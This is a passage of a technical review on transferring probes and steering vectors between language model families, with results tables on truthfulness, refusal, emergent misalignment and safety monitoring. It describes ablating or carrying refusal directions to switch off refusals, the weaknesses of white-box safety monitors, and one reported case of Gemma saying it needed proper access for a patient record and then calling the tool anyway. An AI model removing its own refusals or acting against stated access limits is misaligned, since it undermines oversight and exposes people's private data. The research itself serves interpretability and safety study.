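Sadeghi and Becker tested the rules on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, at a layer just under halfway through each model. They fitted the maps on 12,800 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. Their main concepts were truthfulness, using true and false answers from the TruthfulQA benchmark, and sentiment, using positive and negative Yelp reviews. Neither is a safety property, so the results apply to harmfulness or refusal only by analogy.

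They compared a whole family of directions, computed from the difference in means Δμ and the variation within each class, Σ:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

With a very large λ, this is the ordinary difference in means. A smaller λ adjusts for variation within each class, like the whitened readout that Schwarz used on matched pairs. Within each model, the best direction for reading reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. But the best steering directions lay closer to the difference in means. For truthfulness, a direction near the best readout had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference in means.

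To compare steering vectors fairly, Sadeghi and Becker adjusted each vector's strength until all of them changed the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. They measured how much each vector changed the model's preference for a true answer over a false one, or for positive words over negative ones.

The table shows how much of the target model's native performance the carried directions kept. For reading, this is the share of the native AUROC above 0.5. For steering, it is the share of the native difference-in-means direction's effect. Each cell gives truthfulness first, then sentiment.

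| Source → target | Reading, readout rule | Reading, steering rule | Steering, steering rule | Steering, readout rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 81% / 89% | 62% / 84% | 64% / 93% | 61% / 85% |
| Llama → Gemma | 89% / 86% | 10% / −10% | 44% / 72% | 30% / 32% |
| Qwen → Llama | 83% / 91% | 74% / 86% | 54% / 65% | 39% / 45% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 88% / 91% | 10% / 17% | 53% / 70% | 21% / 28% |
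| Gemma → Llama | 91% / 91% | 83% / 86% | 62% / 70% | −13% / 5% |
| Gemma → Qwen | 89% / 91% | 87% / 85% | 69% / 81% | −3% / 7% |

With the correct rule, reading kept 81% to 91% of native performance and steering kept 44% to 93%. The wrong rule sometimes did little damage, as in the transfer from Llama to Qwen, but it ruined reading in every transfer into Gemma and steering in every transfer out of it. A team that tested the wrong rule on only one pair of models could easily miss the problem.

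The reading figures come from the adjusted directions, not from plain differences in means. Gemma's own difference in means read out poorly, with AUROCs of 0.596 for truthfulness and 0.631 for sentiment, and it stayed poor when carried into the other models (0.52 to 0.58). Across all pairs, the AUROC of a difference in means in the target closely followed its AUROC in the source (correlation 0.98), so a map can't repair a weak readout.

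Reading seems to transfer better than steering in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but part of the gap comes from measuring reading by AUROC. If the native AUROC is 0.97 and the carried direction keeps 85% of the part above 0.5, its AUROC is 0.90. Assuming the scores in both classes follow bell curves of equal width, the carried direction keeps only about 68% of the distance between the classes, and detection at a 1% false-alarm rate would fall from about 63% to 30%. Sadeghi and Becker repeated their comparison using the distance between classes and found that reading kept 65% to 79%, still more than steering in nine of the 12 cases. They did not test detection at a fixed false-alarm rate, so the loss for a gate that allows few false alarms could be much larger than the drop in AUROC.

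The maps explained 48% to 70% of the variation in the target's activations on new neutral text, but only 13% to 47% on the truthfulness and sentiment texts. Some of the lost steering effect may therefore come from a poor map rather than a difference between the models. The 12 results also overlap heavily because they come from only three models. Nine of the 12 were inconclusive by criteria that Sadeghi and Becker had fixed in advance.

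The steering strength did not carry over either. Activations at the chosen layer had a length of about 10 in Llama, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma. Sadeghi and Becker scaled each push to the length of the activation, but still had to make the push ten times smaller relative to that length in Gemma.

A third concept, questions the model can't answer, is closer to refusal. Sadeghi and Becker computed a direction for it and used that direction to make models say "I don't know" to obscure factual questions. Carried readouts kept 89% to 96% of the native AUROC above chance. On questions where the model was wrong and unsure, carried steering vectors produced 30% to 79% of the increase in "I don't know" replies that native vectors produced. Random vectors with the same side effect produced about 16% of the native increase in Llama, 30% in Qwen and 6% in Gemma. Depending on the target model, the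 weakest carried vectors may therefore have worked little better than random ones.

### Rotations and nonlinear maps

An orthogonal map can only rotate or reflect activations, so it preserves lengths and angles. Sadeghi and Becker built one by centring both sets of activations, computing the matrix of covariances between them, and applying a singular value decomposition. This splits the matrix into a rotation, a stretch and another rotation. Dropping the stretch leaves the orthogonal map, known as the Procrustes solution. When the two models have different widths, the map preserves lengths and angles within as many dimensions as the narrower model has.

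For an orthogonal map, the reverse map is the transpose, so the readout rule and the steering rule give the same vector. This removes the risk of choosing the wrong one, but the map can't correct for coordinates that one model stretches more than the other. For reading, the orthogonal map did about as well as the ridge maps in 10 of the 12 cases. It did clearly worse for sentiment carried into Gemma, keeping 57% from Llama and 76% from Qwen, compared with 86% and 91% for the ridge maps. Sadeghi and Becker did not use it for steering.

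Autoencoder maps are more flexible. They pass the activation through a neural network that compresses it and rebuilds it in another model's coordinates. Because such a map is nonlinear, the vector it produces for a given direction depends on the starting activation. For example, if the map squares a number, a shift from 1 to 2 becomes a shift of 3, while a shift from 3 to 4 becomes a shift of 7. The operator has to map the activation before and after the shift, or accept an average of the mapped shifts.

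*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) reports that Oozeer and colleagues (2025) relied mainly on an autoencoder and had mixed or negative results with affine maps (a matrix plus an offset). Oozeer and colleagues fitted their map on the same data that produced the steering vectors, which should help it with the concept in question but makes it less general than a map fitted on neutral text. Bello and colleagues had good results with affine maps between two Gemma models, so it is still unsettled whether a nonlinear map is needed.

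### From a small model to a larger relative

Several apparent successes come from models of different sizes in the same family. These models share a tokenizer and probably much of their training data, so they are an easier case than models from unrelated families.

Bello and colleagues fitted an affine map from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B on ten million tokens, which took about 200 minutes on one machine. For the instruction-tuned versions, a third of the text came from chatbot conversations. They computed a direction in one model from 128 everyday instructions and 128 harmful requests, mapped it to the other model, and tried to use it to switch off refusals. Whichever model the direction came from, it had about the same effect as one computed in the receiving model.

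The refusal test used only 15 samples at each steering strength, and a judge model rated whether each reply was harmless, not whether it was a refusal. Bello and colleagues also add the map's offset to the carried steering vector, although the offset should cancel. A large offset could make every carried vector point in nearly the same direction. Steering with the offset alone would have tested this.

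In a second test, they steered the 9-billion-parameter model on 13 sets of multiple-choice questions about its attitudes. For each question, they compared the model's preference between the two answers under the native vector with its preference under the carried one. The average correlation ranged from 0.73 to 0.98. But the same model answered the same questions both times, so its preferences would correlate even if neither vector had any effect. Results for a random vector would have shown how much of the correlation came from the steering.

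In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) trained an affine map from a smaller model to a larger one together with a second map back, using a penalty that encouraged each to undo the other. They derived the same two transfer rules that Sadeghi and Becker later compared. To check the maps, they started processing a text in one model and finished it in the other. Starting in Gemma-2-2B and finishing in Gemma-2-9B gave a prediction loss of 3.28, compared with 2.52 for the small model alone and 2.36 for the large one, so the upward map lost a good deal of information.

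In the smallest pair of models, a probe trained on Pythia-70M (70 million parameters) had about the same average accuracy on Pythia-160M, across eight datasets, as a probe trained directly on Pythia-160M.

Chen and colleagues steered the language of replies using the difference in means between English text and text in another language. The table gives the share of 163 replies that were in the target language, for some of the 20 languages. Without steering, the share was 1% or less.

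| Language | 9B model, native vector | 9B model, vector from 2B | 2B model, native vector | 2B model, vector from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% | 81% | 79% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% | 74% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% | 69% | 48% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% | 85% | 48% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% | 42% | 2% |
| French | 9% | 69% | 83% | 77% |

Transfer was almost perfect for some languages and failed for others, which an average would hide. It worked better for languages that were more common in OpenWebText, the collection of web pages used to fit the maps. The maps may have been fitted on too little Greek and Czech. For French, the native vector barely worked in the larger model, so the fact that the transferred vector beat it is weak evidence of good transfer.

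Chen and colleagues had weaker results when they tried to make instruction-tuned models follow formatting instructions. They suspect the maps were the cause, because the steering vectors came from the last token of a chat prompt and the maps were fitted without template tokens. If they are right, the same problem could affect refusal directions, which researchers often compute at these tokens. The map's training data should then include chat-formatted prompts, with activations from the positions where the direction will be used.

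A third method needs no text. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) takes the output-matrix vectors for 100,000 tokens in two models and fits a matrix from one set to the other by least squares. It then uses that matrix to carry steering vectors from the middle layers of one model to the other. The method requires the two models to share a vocabulary, and the paper tests it only within the Llama 3 and GPT-2 families.

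Vectors for seven behaviours were carried from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion, and in most cases they changed its multiple-choice answers in much the same way as native vectors did. One of the behaviours was refusal, but in an example question about whether there is a God, the "refusal" is an answer that declines to give an opinion, so the result is weak evidence about refusing harmful requests. In GPT-2 models, carried vectors for toxicity mostly reduced toxic text about as much as native ones did.

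The success of Lee, Weber and colleagues is a little surprising given the two rules. They steered with a map between output vectors, which resembles the readout rule because the output matrix converts activations into token scores. The map should work if the two models are related by something close to a rotation, since the rules then agree. It could fail badly between models whose coordinates are stretched differently, as with Gemma in Sadeghi and Becker's tests.

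### When random directions also work

*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against targeted steering across families. Syed fine-tuned four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral families, on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. Fine-tuning made them insert code into replies to unrelated questions, which Syed calls code spillover. On 115 test prompts, spillover rose from four replies in each original model to between 43 and 76 in each fine-tuned model.

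The direction is the fine-tuned model's average activation minus the original model's, both measured on the same 115 prompts at the last prompt token and final layer. Subtracting it should reverse the change from fine-tuning. Syed also used ridge regression to map each model's direction into the other three models, then subtracted the mapped direction there.

Each vector had three controls of the same length. The first was a random direction and the second was orthogonal to the vector. The third came from the wrong layer for native vectors and from the wrong source model for mapped ones. A vector passed a control if the control reduced spillover by less than half as much as the vector did. The table lists the native vectors and the mapped ones that had a clear effect.

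| Vector | Replies with code, before → after | Random control | Orthogonal control | Wrong layer or source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, native | 70 → 32 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Llama, native | 83 → 32 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Ministral, native | 55 → 17 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Gemma, native | 49 → 28 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Gemma → Qwen | 70 → 27 | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Qwen → Llama | 79 → 33 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
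| Gemma → Llama | 79 → 56 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Qwen → Ministral | 55 → 30 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Gemma → Ministral | 55 → 35 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Ministral → Llama | 82 → 69 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The native vectors cut spillover by 21 to 51 replies out of 115. Three passed every control. Gemma's vector failed against one random vector but passed against three others, so its result is borderline.

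Every mapped vector failed the random control, and all but one failed the orthogonal control. Two still had large effects. The vector mapped from Gemma cut Qwen's spillover by 43 replies, more than Qwen's native vector did, and the one mapped from Qwen cut Llama's by 46. The other six changed at most one reply. Syed concludes that the mapped vectors do change behaviour, but that the change doesn't depend on their particular direction.

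Random vectors worked here but not in the native tests. In Qwen's final layer, a random vector as long as the native one had almost no effect, while a random vector as long as the one mapped from Gemma achieved at least half of a 43-reply reduction. The obvious explanation is that the mapped vector was much longer, since Syed's steering formula doesn't rescale vectors to a common length. Syed suggests instead that the target model may be sensitive to disturbances near the misalignment direction. Steering with the mapped vector at the native vector's length would help distinguish the two explanations.

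A non-specific push can also easily look successful on this measure, because the count falls whenever the model stops writing code, for any reason. Syed excluded vectors that made the replies incoherent, but a milder disturbance might interrupt the habit just as well. Sadeghi and Becker used measures that are harder to satisfy by accident, because the push has to favour true answers over false ones or positive words over negative ones.

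Syed's maps may also have been poor. He fitted them on the 115 test prompts, far fewer than the 2,304 coordinates in a Gemma-2-2B activation. Sadeghi and Becker used more than 100 times as many texts. A ridge map with no offset, as in Syed's formula, can produce only weighted sums of the 115 activations recorded in the target model. The failure is therefore strong evidence against these mapped vectors, but weaker evidence against linear maps in general.

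Syed is more optimistic about detection, and suggests that a misaligned reference model from one family could help to screen models from another. In 11 of the 12 pairs, a mapped direction separated activations of the fine-tuned target model from those of the original with 72% to 93% accuracy. In the remaining pair, Qwen to Gemma, accuracy was 23%, worse than guessing. The estimates for all three pairs into Gemma were very uncertain, with confidence intervals such as 8% to 97%.

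He carried the readouts with the steering rule, which may explain some of this instability, since that rule worked badly for reading in Sadeghi and Becker's newer Gemma model. The accuracy figures are probably optimistic because they come from the prompts used to fit the maps. They also did not predict how well a direction would control the model. The direction mapped from Ministral to Qwen was 85% accurate but reduced the number of replies with code by only one, while the direction from Qwen to Llama was 77% accurate and reduced it by 46.

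### Which successes had controls

| Study | What the researchers fitted | Model pairs | Steering result | Steering compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bello and colleagues | Affine map, ten million tokens | Gemma-2 2B and 9B | Refusal removed about as well as natively, in 15 samples | No steering, native vector |
| Chen and colleagues | Two affine maps that undo each other | Gemma-2 2B and 9B | From near-native to no effect, depending on the language | No steering, native vector |
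| Lee, Weber and colleagues | Matrix between output vectors of 100,000 tokens | Within Llama 3 and within GPT-2 | Similar to native in most cases | No steering, native vector |
| Sadeghi and Becker | Separate ridge maps, 12,800 texts | Llama, Qwen and Gemma | 44% to 93% of the native effect | Native vector, wrong transfer rule; random vectors for "I don't know" |
| Syed | Ridge maps, 115 prompts | Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral | Up to 46 fewer replies with code | Native, random, orthogonal and wrong-source vectors |

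The three within-family studies did not compare steering against random vectors. The language results are convincing without this control, because a random vector is very unlikely to make a model answer in German. Refusal is a much less specific outcome, so the control matters far more for the refusal result from Bello and colleagues.

The tests by Sadeghi and Becker fall in between. For truthfulness and sentiment, the wrong transfer rule served as a partial control. Gemma's vector had almost no effect when carried into Llama or Qwen by the wrong rule, but achieved 62% to 81% of the native effect when carried by the right one, with the same side effect on neutral text. That is good evidence that the direction mattered. They also compared the carried vectors with vectors computed from shuffled labels. In ten of 12 cases, the carried vector was closer to the target's native direction. In the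 other two, both transfers of sentiment into Gemma, it was no closer but still achieved at least 70% of the native steering effect, so similarity to the native direction isn't a reliable test of whether a vector will steer the model either.

Evidence from nonlinear methods is still inconclusive. Syed reports that Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) used crosscoders, networks that learn a shared set of features for two models, to transfer sycophancy steering vectors between Llama and Qwen, but ran no random or orthogonal controls.

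A fitted map is less useful in practice for a harmfulness or refusal gate than these successes suggest, because checking the carried readout and choosing its threshold still take labelled examples, and a native direction often needs only about 100 per class. A map is more useful when the contrast is hard to get from the target model. Syed's screening proposal is one such case, because an auditor who suspects that a model was fine-tuned on harmful data may have no misaligned version of the same model to compare it with.

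## Can shared reference prompts replace a fitted map?

Fitting a map takes many texts and a separate calculation for each pair of models. An alternative that takes less work is to run the same few hundred prompts, known as anchors, through every model and describe each activation by its similarity to the anchors' activations. Mistral 7B's activations have 4,096 coordinates and Qwen2.5-7B's have 3,584, but with 300 anchors, an activation from either model becomes a list of 300 similarities. Each position in the list refers to the same anchor for both models, so a program can compare the lists directly.

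Anchors have transferred readouts well between several model families, but not reliably to Gemma. There is less evidence for steering, and most of it comes from one target model.

### Relative representations

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, proposed replacing each vector x with its cosine similarities to k anchors:

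r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), …, cos(x, aₖ))

A cosine depends only on the angle between two vectors, so r(x) stays the same if the whole space rotates, reflects or changes scale. It changes if every vector shifts by the same amount, so later versions subtract an average first. The method assumes that separately trained networks place the same data at nearly the same angles.

Moschella and colleagues tested this on FastText and Word2Vec, two sets of word vectors trained on different text. Across about 20,000 shared words, a word's two vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.01. Converting the vectors with 300 random anchors raised the average to 0.86.

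They also trained classifiers on one text encoder's anchor similarities and tested them on another's. On a question-sorting task, the average F1 score fell about 12 points, from 88.1 with the original encoder to 75.9 with the different one. Classifiers trained on ordinary vectors fell from 91.7 to 21.5.

If two models arrange the data at different angles, their anchor similarities will differ too. *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment* (2023) relaxes the assumption that the angles match by fitting a map. In tests on vision models, *SEMASIA* (2026) found that a fitted linear map consistently beat an anchor-based projection. A better similarity measure can also help: *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* (2025) measures distances along the curved surface on which the data lie, which consistently matched representations better than cosines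 did.

### Carrying a direction through the anchors

Anchor Coordinate Space (ACS), a method from May 2026, uses anchors to carry directions between language models. Its developers outline it in a Korean-language summary, *서로 다른 LLM family 사이에서도 refusal, sentiment 같은 behavioral direction*. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run 300 anchor prompts through a model and record their activations at one layer. The developers took 20 prompts from each of 15 benchmarks, which cover facts, reasoning, toxicity and safety, among other subjects.
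2. Subtract the average anchor activation from each anchor, then scale each result to length one. These vectors form the rows of a matrix Â.
3. Compute a native difference in means, v, from 100 pairs of labelled prompts. Its anchor coordinates are its dot products with the anchors, c = Âv.
4. Do the same in several source models and average their coordinates. The developers call the result the canonical direction.
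5. In a new model, build Â from the same anchors and reconstruct the direction as v = Âᵀc.

The last step sums the new model's anchor vectors, weighted by the coordinates. If c is positive for harmful anchors and negative for harmless ones, the sum is a weighted version of the new model's difference in means. The weights, which in effect label the anchors, come from the source models, while the activations come from the new model. None of these steps minimises a loss, so the carried direction is still training-free.

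In the following example, model B is an exact copy of model A, rotated by 90°. The example skips the centring step because two centred anchors always point in opposite directions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Anchor 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| Correct direction | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Anchor coordinates | (0, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) |

The coordinates match exactly, but the reconstruction in B is 0 × (0, 1) + 0.8 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (−0.64, 0.48), which points 37° away from the correct direction.

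The error arises because the anchors overlap. Within one model, projecting and reconstructing turns v into ÂᵀÂv, which equals v only if ÂᵀÂ is the identity matrix. Otherwise the result is skewed towards directions that many anchors share. The reconstruction also loses any part of v outside the anchors' span. After centring, 300 anchors span at most 299 dimensions, compared with 4,096 in Mistral.

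A pseudo-inverse would recover (−1, 0) in the example. Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues used this kind of inverse in *Latent Space Translation via Inverse Relative Projection* (2024), and *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) gives the full formula. But inversion is unstable when anchors are similar. If two anchors are 6° apart, an error of 0.01 in one coordinate can become an error of about 0.1 in the reconstructed vector. Maiorca and colleagues therefore removed near-duplicate anchors and averaged several reconstructions. On the same question-sorting task, classifiers moved between encoders reached 73% accuracy, compared with 87% on their original encoders and 22% without translation. The formula in ACS avoids this instability but does not correct the distortion.

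ACS is still a linear map. It carries a direction v from A to B by multiplying it by Â_BᵀÂ_A, a matrix computed directly from the anchors. The reverse map is the transpose of this matrix, so the separate rules for carrying readouts and steering vectors give the same result here.

### Detection in a model left out of training

The ACS developers tested five instruction-tuned models on ten properties, including refusal, toxicity, sentiment, sycophancy and whether a prompt is about maths. They first compared the models' directions in anchor coordinates. The average cosine similarity was 0.79 among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, but 0.19 between Gemma and these four. For refusal alone, the cosines ranged from 0.87 to 0.94 among the four and from 0.23 to 0.30 with Gemma.

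They then held out each model in turn and trained logistic probes on the anchor coordinates of the other four. Binary probes separated prompts with a property from prompts without it. A ten-way probe identified which of the ten properties a prompt represented. ACS also has a zero-shot score that needs no probe, but the results below come from the trained probes.

The last two columns show how well the refusal probe worked on new datasets without retraining. The developers had trained it on WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts.

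| Model left out | Mean AUROC, ten properties | Ten-way accuracy | AUROC, JailbreakBench | AUROC, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

For the first four models, AUROC averaged 0.95 and ten-way accuracy averaged 0.83. JailbreakBench was harder than XSTest, partly because its harmless requests include borderline ones, such as a story whose main character uses heroin. XSTest also supplied 20 of the anchors, which may have improved its results, although the developers found no exact overlap between anchors and test prompts for the ten properties.

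With Mistral as the target, AUROC rose only from 0.952 with 75 anchors to 0.959 with 600. A single source model gave an AUROC of 0.922 to 0.951, compared with 0.956 for all four. More sources helped the ten-way probe, mainly by diluting Gemma's influence. The probe's accuracy was 0.472 with Gemma as the only source, 0.799 with Llama alone and 0.838 with all four.

### Good ranking and bad decisions in Gemma

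Gemma had an AUROC of 0.97 on maths, but the ten-way probe classified only 1% of its maths prompts correctly. These results come from different probes and are compatible. For example, if the maths score is 5 for every maths prompt and at most 2 for every other prompt, the AUROC is perfect. But if the refusal score is 8 for every prompt, a classifier that picks the highest score will still label all the maths prompts as refusal.

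Something similar probably happened here. In Gemma, the ten-way probe classified none of the prompts for emotion, gender bias or race bias correctly, but it assigned 96% of JailbreakBench's harmful requests and 97% of XSTest's to refusal. A probe that assigned nearly everything to refusal would also produce these high figures, so the AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.78 are a better guide to how well it detected harm.

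A gate that kept a threshold from the source models could likewise rank prompts well and still make bad decisions.

Gemma's disagreement with the other families also varied by property. Its maths direction had a cosine of 0.62 to 0.63 with theirs, while the cosines for factual questions and science were slightly negative. A team can't assume that one property will transfer into a model just because another did.

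### A separate test with frozen probes

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Tim Bakker and Christos Louizos tested anchors on more demanding monitoring tasks. They measured angles instead of cosines, and joined the activations from all layers into one vector before comparing it with the anchors, so they didn't need to choose a matching layer in each model. They trained a probe on one model, froze it and applied it to a second model without using any labels from the second model.

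For the safety task, the probe read activations from a model's reply and predicted whether Llama Guard 3 would label the reply unsafe. The table gives the AUROC on two sets of prompts. The main pool contained six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

| Probe and target | BeaverTails | Toxic-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Native probe, main pool | 0.949 | 0.875 |
| Carried probe, main pool | 0.864 | 0.836 |
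| Carried probe, OLMo-3-7B | 0.792 | 0.876 |
| Carried probe, Gemma-3-12B | 0.630 | 0.726 |
| Carried probe, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.575 | 0.669 |

In the main pool, carried probes kept 85% of the native probes' above-chance AUROC on these safety tasks. They lost more when Bakker and Louizos measured detection at a 10% false-alarm rate. The BeaverTails results for the last three models are uncertain because only 1.0% to 4.8% of their replies were unsafe.

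Gemma was a weak target for safety monitoring here too, but probes that predicted the correct answer to trivia questions averaged an AUROC of 0.936 on Gemma-3. A fitted map may work better on Gemma, since the maps from Sadeghi and Becker transferred truthfulness and sentiment readouts to the same model with little loss. A fair comparison would test both methods on the same safety task.

A carried probe can also fail even when the information is available in the target model. On maths problems, probes had to predict whether a solution in progress would turn out to be correct. Carried probes reached an AUROC of only 0.524 on GPT-OSS, while probes trained on GPT-OSS itself reached about 0.785.

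Bakker and Louizos also test copying probes directly between models, which most studies of unrelated models do not. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same width and number of layers, so an ordinary probe from one can be applied to the other unchanged. Copied probes performed at chance, while anchor-based probes transferred well. All the probes were trained, and the study did not test steering.

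### What could inflate the detection scores

A probe may score well on some of the ACS tests by recognising which dataset a prompt came from, because four of the ten properties contrast prompts from different sources. For toxicity, the positive examples are online comments and the negative ones are news articles. For maths, the positive examples are word problems and the negative ones are exam questions on other subjects.

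The binary results are mixed on whether high scores come from recognising the dataset. Maths, factual questions, toxicity and sycophancy were almost perfectly separable, and the first three contrast different datasets. For emotion, where both classes come from one dataset, AUROC averaged only 0.77 in the four aligned models. But the two bias properties also draw on a single dataset and averaged 0.96 and 0.97, so that can't explain every high score.

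The ten-way test is more vulnerable. The developers used only positive examples to avoid shortcuts from negative ones, but the positive examples still come from different datasets. The exception is BBQ, a bias benchmark that supplies both the gender-bias and race-bias prompts, and the probe tended to confuse these two categories. In Mistral, it recognised all the gender-bias prompts but only 1% of the race-bias prompts. A classifier that relied only on a prompt's source dataset would make the same kind of mistake.

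The average cosine of 0.79 between ACS directions may also be partly due to using the same prompts in every model. In *Same Benchmark, Same Subspace*, Kim and Lee (2026) compared the directions that separate correct from incorrect answers in 50 models. Even unrelated models had closely aligned directions on the same benchmark, but directions from different benchmarks were nearly perpendicular. The JailbreakBench and XSTest results are stronger evidence than the cosine that the refusal readout carries over, because the probe was trained on other data.

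The choice of layers could have given the method access to labels it is supposed to do without. The ACS developers read each model at a different depth, from three-eighths in Llama to three-quarters in Qwen, and plotted the agreement between families at each depth. Calculating that agreement for a new model requires its own labelled directions, so choosing its layer from the plot would use target labels. This would have made little difference to ranking. Reading all five models at five-eighths of their depth gave an average AUROC of 0.907, within 0.003 of the main result, and every depth from one-half to seven-eighths gave at least 0.893.

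As with a fitted map, carrying a single direction saves little work, because a native direction takes 200 labelled prompts here, fewer than the 300 anchors. Anchors save computation when a team wants to carry many directions. Finding native directions for ten properties would take 2,000 labelled prompts, while the same 300 anchors would work for all ten.

### Steering Mistral

In the main steering test, the developers reconstructed directions in Mistral from the other four models. They added each reconstructed vector at strengths from −5 to +5 and compared its effect with those of Mistral's native direction and a random vector. They counted a reply as a refusal if Llama Guard 3 labelled it safe.

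The table gives refusal rates at strengths of −5 and +5. The last column compares the change between these strengths with the native direction's change, after subtracting the random vector's change from both.

| Prompts | No steering | Carried direction | Native direction | Random vector | Share of native effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 81% | 64% → 86% | 58% → 89% | 79% → 82% | 68% |
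| JailbreakBench | 33% | 22% → 65% | 10% → 54% | 40% → 47% | 97% |
| XSTest | 86% | 54% → 100% | 39% → 94% | 86% → 88% | 83% |

The carried direction clearly had some control over the score. It moved the score opposite ways at +5 and −5, whereas a general disturbance would tend to have the same effect at both. It was less effective for other properties, producing 37% of the native direction's effect for sentiment and 50% for emotion. On the bias tests, neither the carried nor the native direction had a consistent effect.

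The largest reported increase in refusals, 46 percentage points, is the difference between steering at −5 and at +5 on XSTest. An operator would start from the unsteered model, and the gain from there was only 14 points on XSTest. The largest gain over the unsteered model was 32 points, on JailbreakBench, and the developers' Korean summary uses this figure. The random vector raised the JailbreakBench score by 14 points, so the carried direction's advantage over it at +5 was 18 points.

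Some of the remaining gain may not come from refusals, because Llama Guard 3 can also label a harmless answer safe, and possibly a garbled one. Garbled replies are a real risk at these strengths. In a maths test, a random vector at a strength of 5 cut Mistral's accuracy from 64% to 14%. The refusal score doesn't measure coherence or whether steering also makes the model refuse ordinary requests.

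The random control was also weak. The developers drew one random vector from all 4,096 dimensions, so on average only about 7% of its squared length would lie in the space spanned by the anchors. A reconstructed direction lies entirely within that space, where steering may affect the model more. Bosco and Srinivasan used a stricter control in their experiments with fitted maps. They passed a random source direction through the map and removed any component along the target's refusal direction before steering with it. The equivalent test for ACS would be to reconstruct a vector from random anchor coordinates, remove its refusal component and steer with it at the same length as the carried direction.

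## Why do directions stay tied to the model they came from?

Fitted maps and shared anchors correct for the fact that separately trained models use different coordinates, which is why directions copied between them perform at chance. If coordinates were the only problem, a good map would make a carried direction as useful as a native one. In practice, carried steering vectors often lost much of their effect, and Gemma stayed out of line with the other families in the anchor tests. At least five other causes contribute:

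- the layer and component where the model writes the signal
- the token position and chat template
- the model's own policy on what to refuse
- the number of directions that can produce the behaviour
- the gap between predicting a behaviour and changing it

The last cause matters most for a gate that steers. A recent study of agents shows this cause within single models, where coordinates are not a factor.

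### One recipe in five models

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in chat also refuse to carry them out with tools. Its 2,304 prompts covered finance, healthcare, education and law, and half were harmful. Each request came in three versions: plain chat, chat with tools available, and chat with tools and added pressure to comply. Twenty fixed rules flagged unsafe tool calls, such as retrieving a patient's record with protected health information included.

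The models refused 44% to 76% of the harmful chat requests. With tools available and no added pressure, they made unsafe calls on 10% to 52% of the requests they had refused in chat. In one case, Gemma wrote that it could not fetch a patient's record without a proper access request, but called the tool anyway.

For each model, Gupta and colleagues computed the difference in means between harmful and harmless chat prompts at the token where the model starts its reply. They used the layer where this difference was longest, searching between 35% and 85% of the model's depth. They then ran four tests:

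- **Prediction:** does a low score on a tool-enabled prompt predict an unsafe call?
- **Ablation:** does removing the direction at every layer reduce refusals of harmful chat requests?
- **Addition:** does adding the full difference make the model refuse harmless chat requests?
- **Patching:** do unsafe calls disappear when the score on a tool-enabled prompt is reset to its value on the matching chat prompt?

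| Model | AUROC for unsafe calls | Harmful requests refused, before → after ablation | Harmless requests refused, before → after addition | Unsafe calls removed by patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R 7B | 0.768 | 68% → 33% | 0% → 41% | 34% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.760 | 49% → 33% | 0% → 0% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.864 | 71% → 59% | 1% → 24% | 13% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.808 | 78% → 94% | 0% → 33% | 24% |
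| Gemma 3 27B | 0.790 | 66% → 100% | 0% → 1% | 90% |

The direction predicted unsafe calls in every model, but ablating it reduced refusals in three models and increased them in the other two. Adding it made Qwen and Llama refuse harmless requests and did almost nothing in Mistral or Gemma. The result for Command R is unreliable because half of its replies after addition were degenerate. Llama's results are less certain because its unsafe-call rate varied between experiments, from 29% in the main test to 61% before patching.

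Patching worked mostly by stopping the model from calling a tool. In Gemma, 87% of the unsafe calls disappeared and only 3% became safe calls. Across the five models, 80% to 96% of the calls that remained after patching were still unsafe. The direction therefore affected whether a model called a tool more than whether the call was safe.

This may also explain part of the predictive accuracy. Between 73% and 100% of the models' tool calls on harmful requests were unsafe, so a score that predicted only tool calls would also predict unsafe calls well.

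### How a direction can predict everywhere and control only some models

A direction's AUROC depends on whether its score varies with the behaviour across prompts. Its steering effect depends on what the later layers do when the score changes. For a small push, adding αr̂ changes the log-odds of refusal by about

α(g·r̂)

where g gives the sensitivity of the log-odds to each coordinate of the activation. AUROC doesn't involve g at all. Two models can therefore have the same AUROC while g·r̂ is large in one and close to zero or negative in the other.

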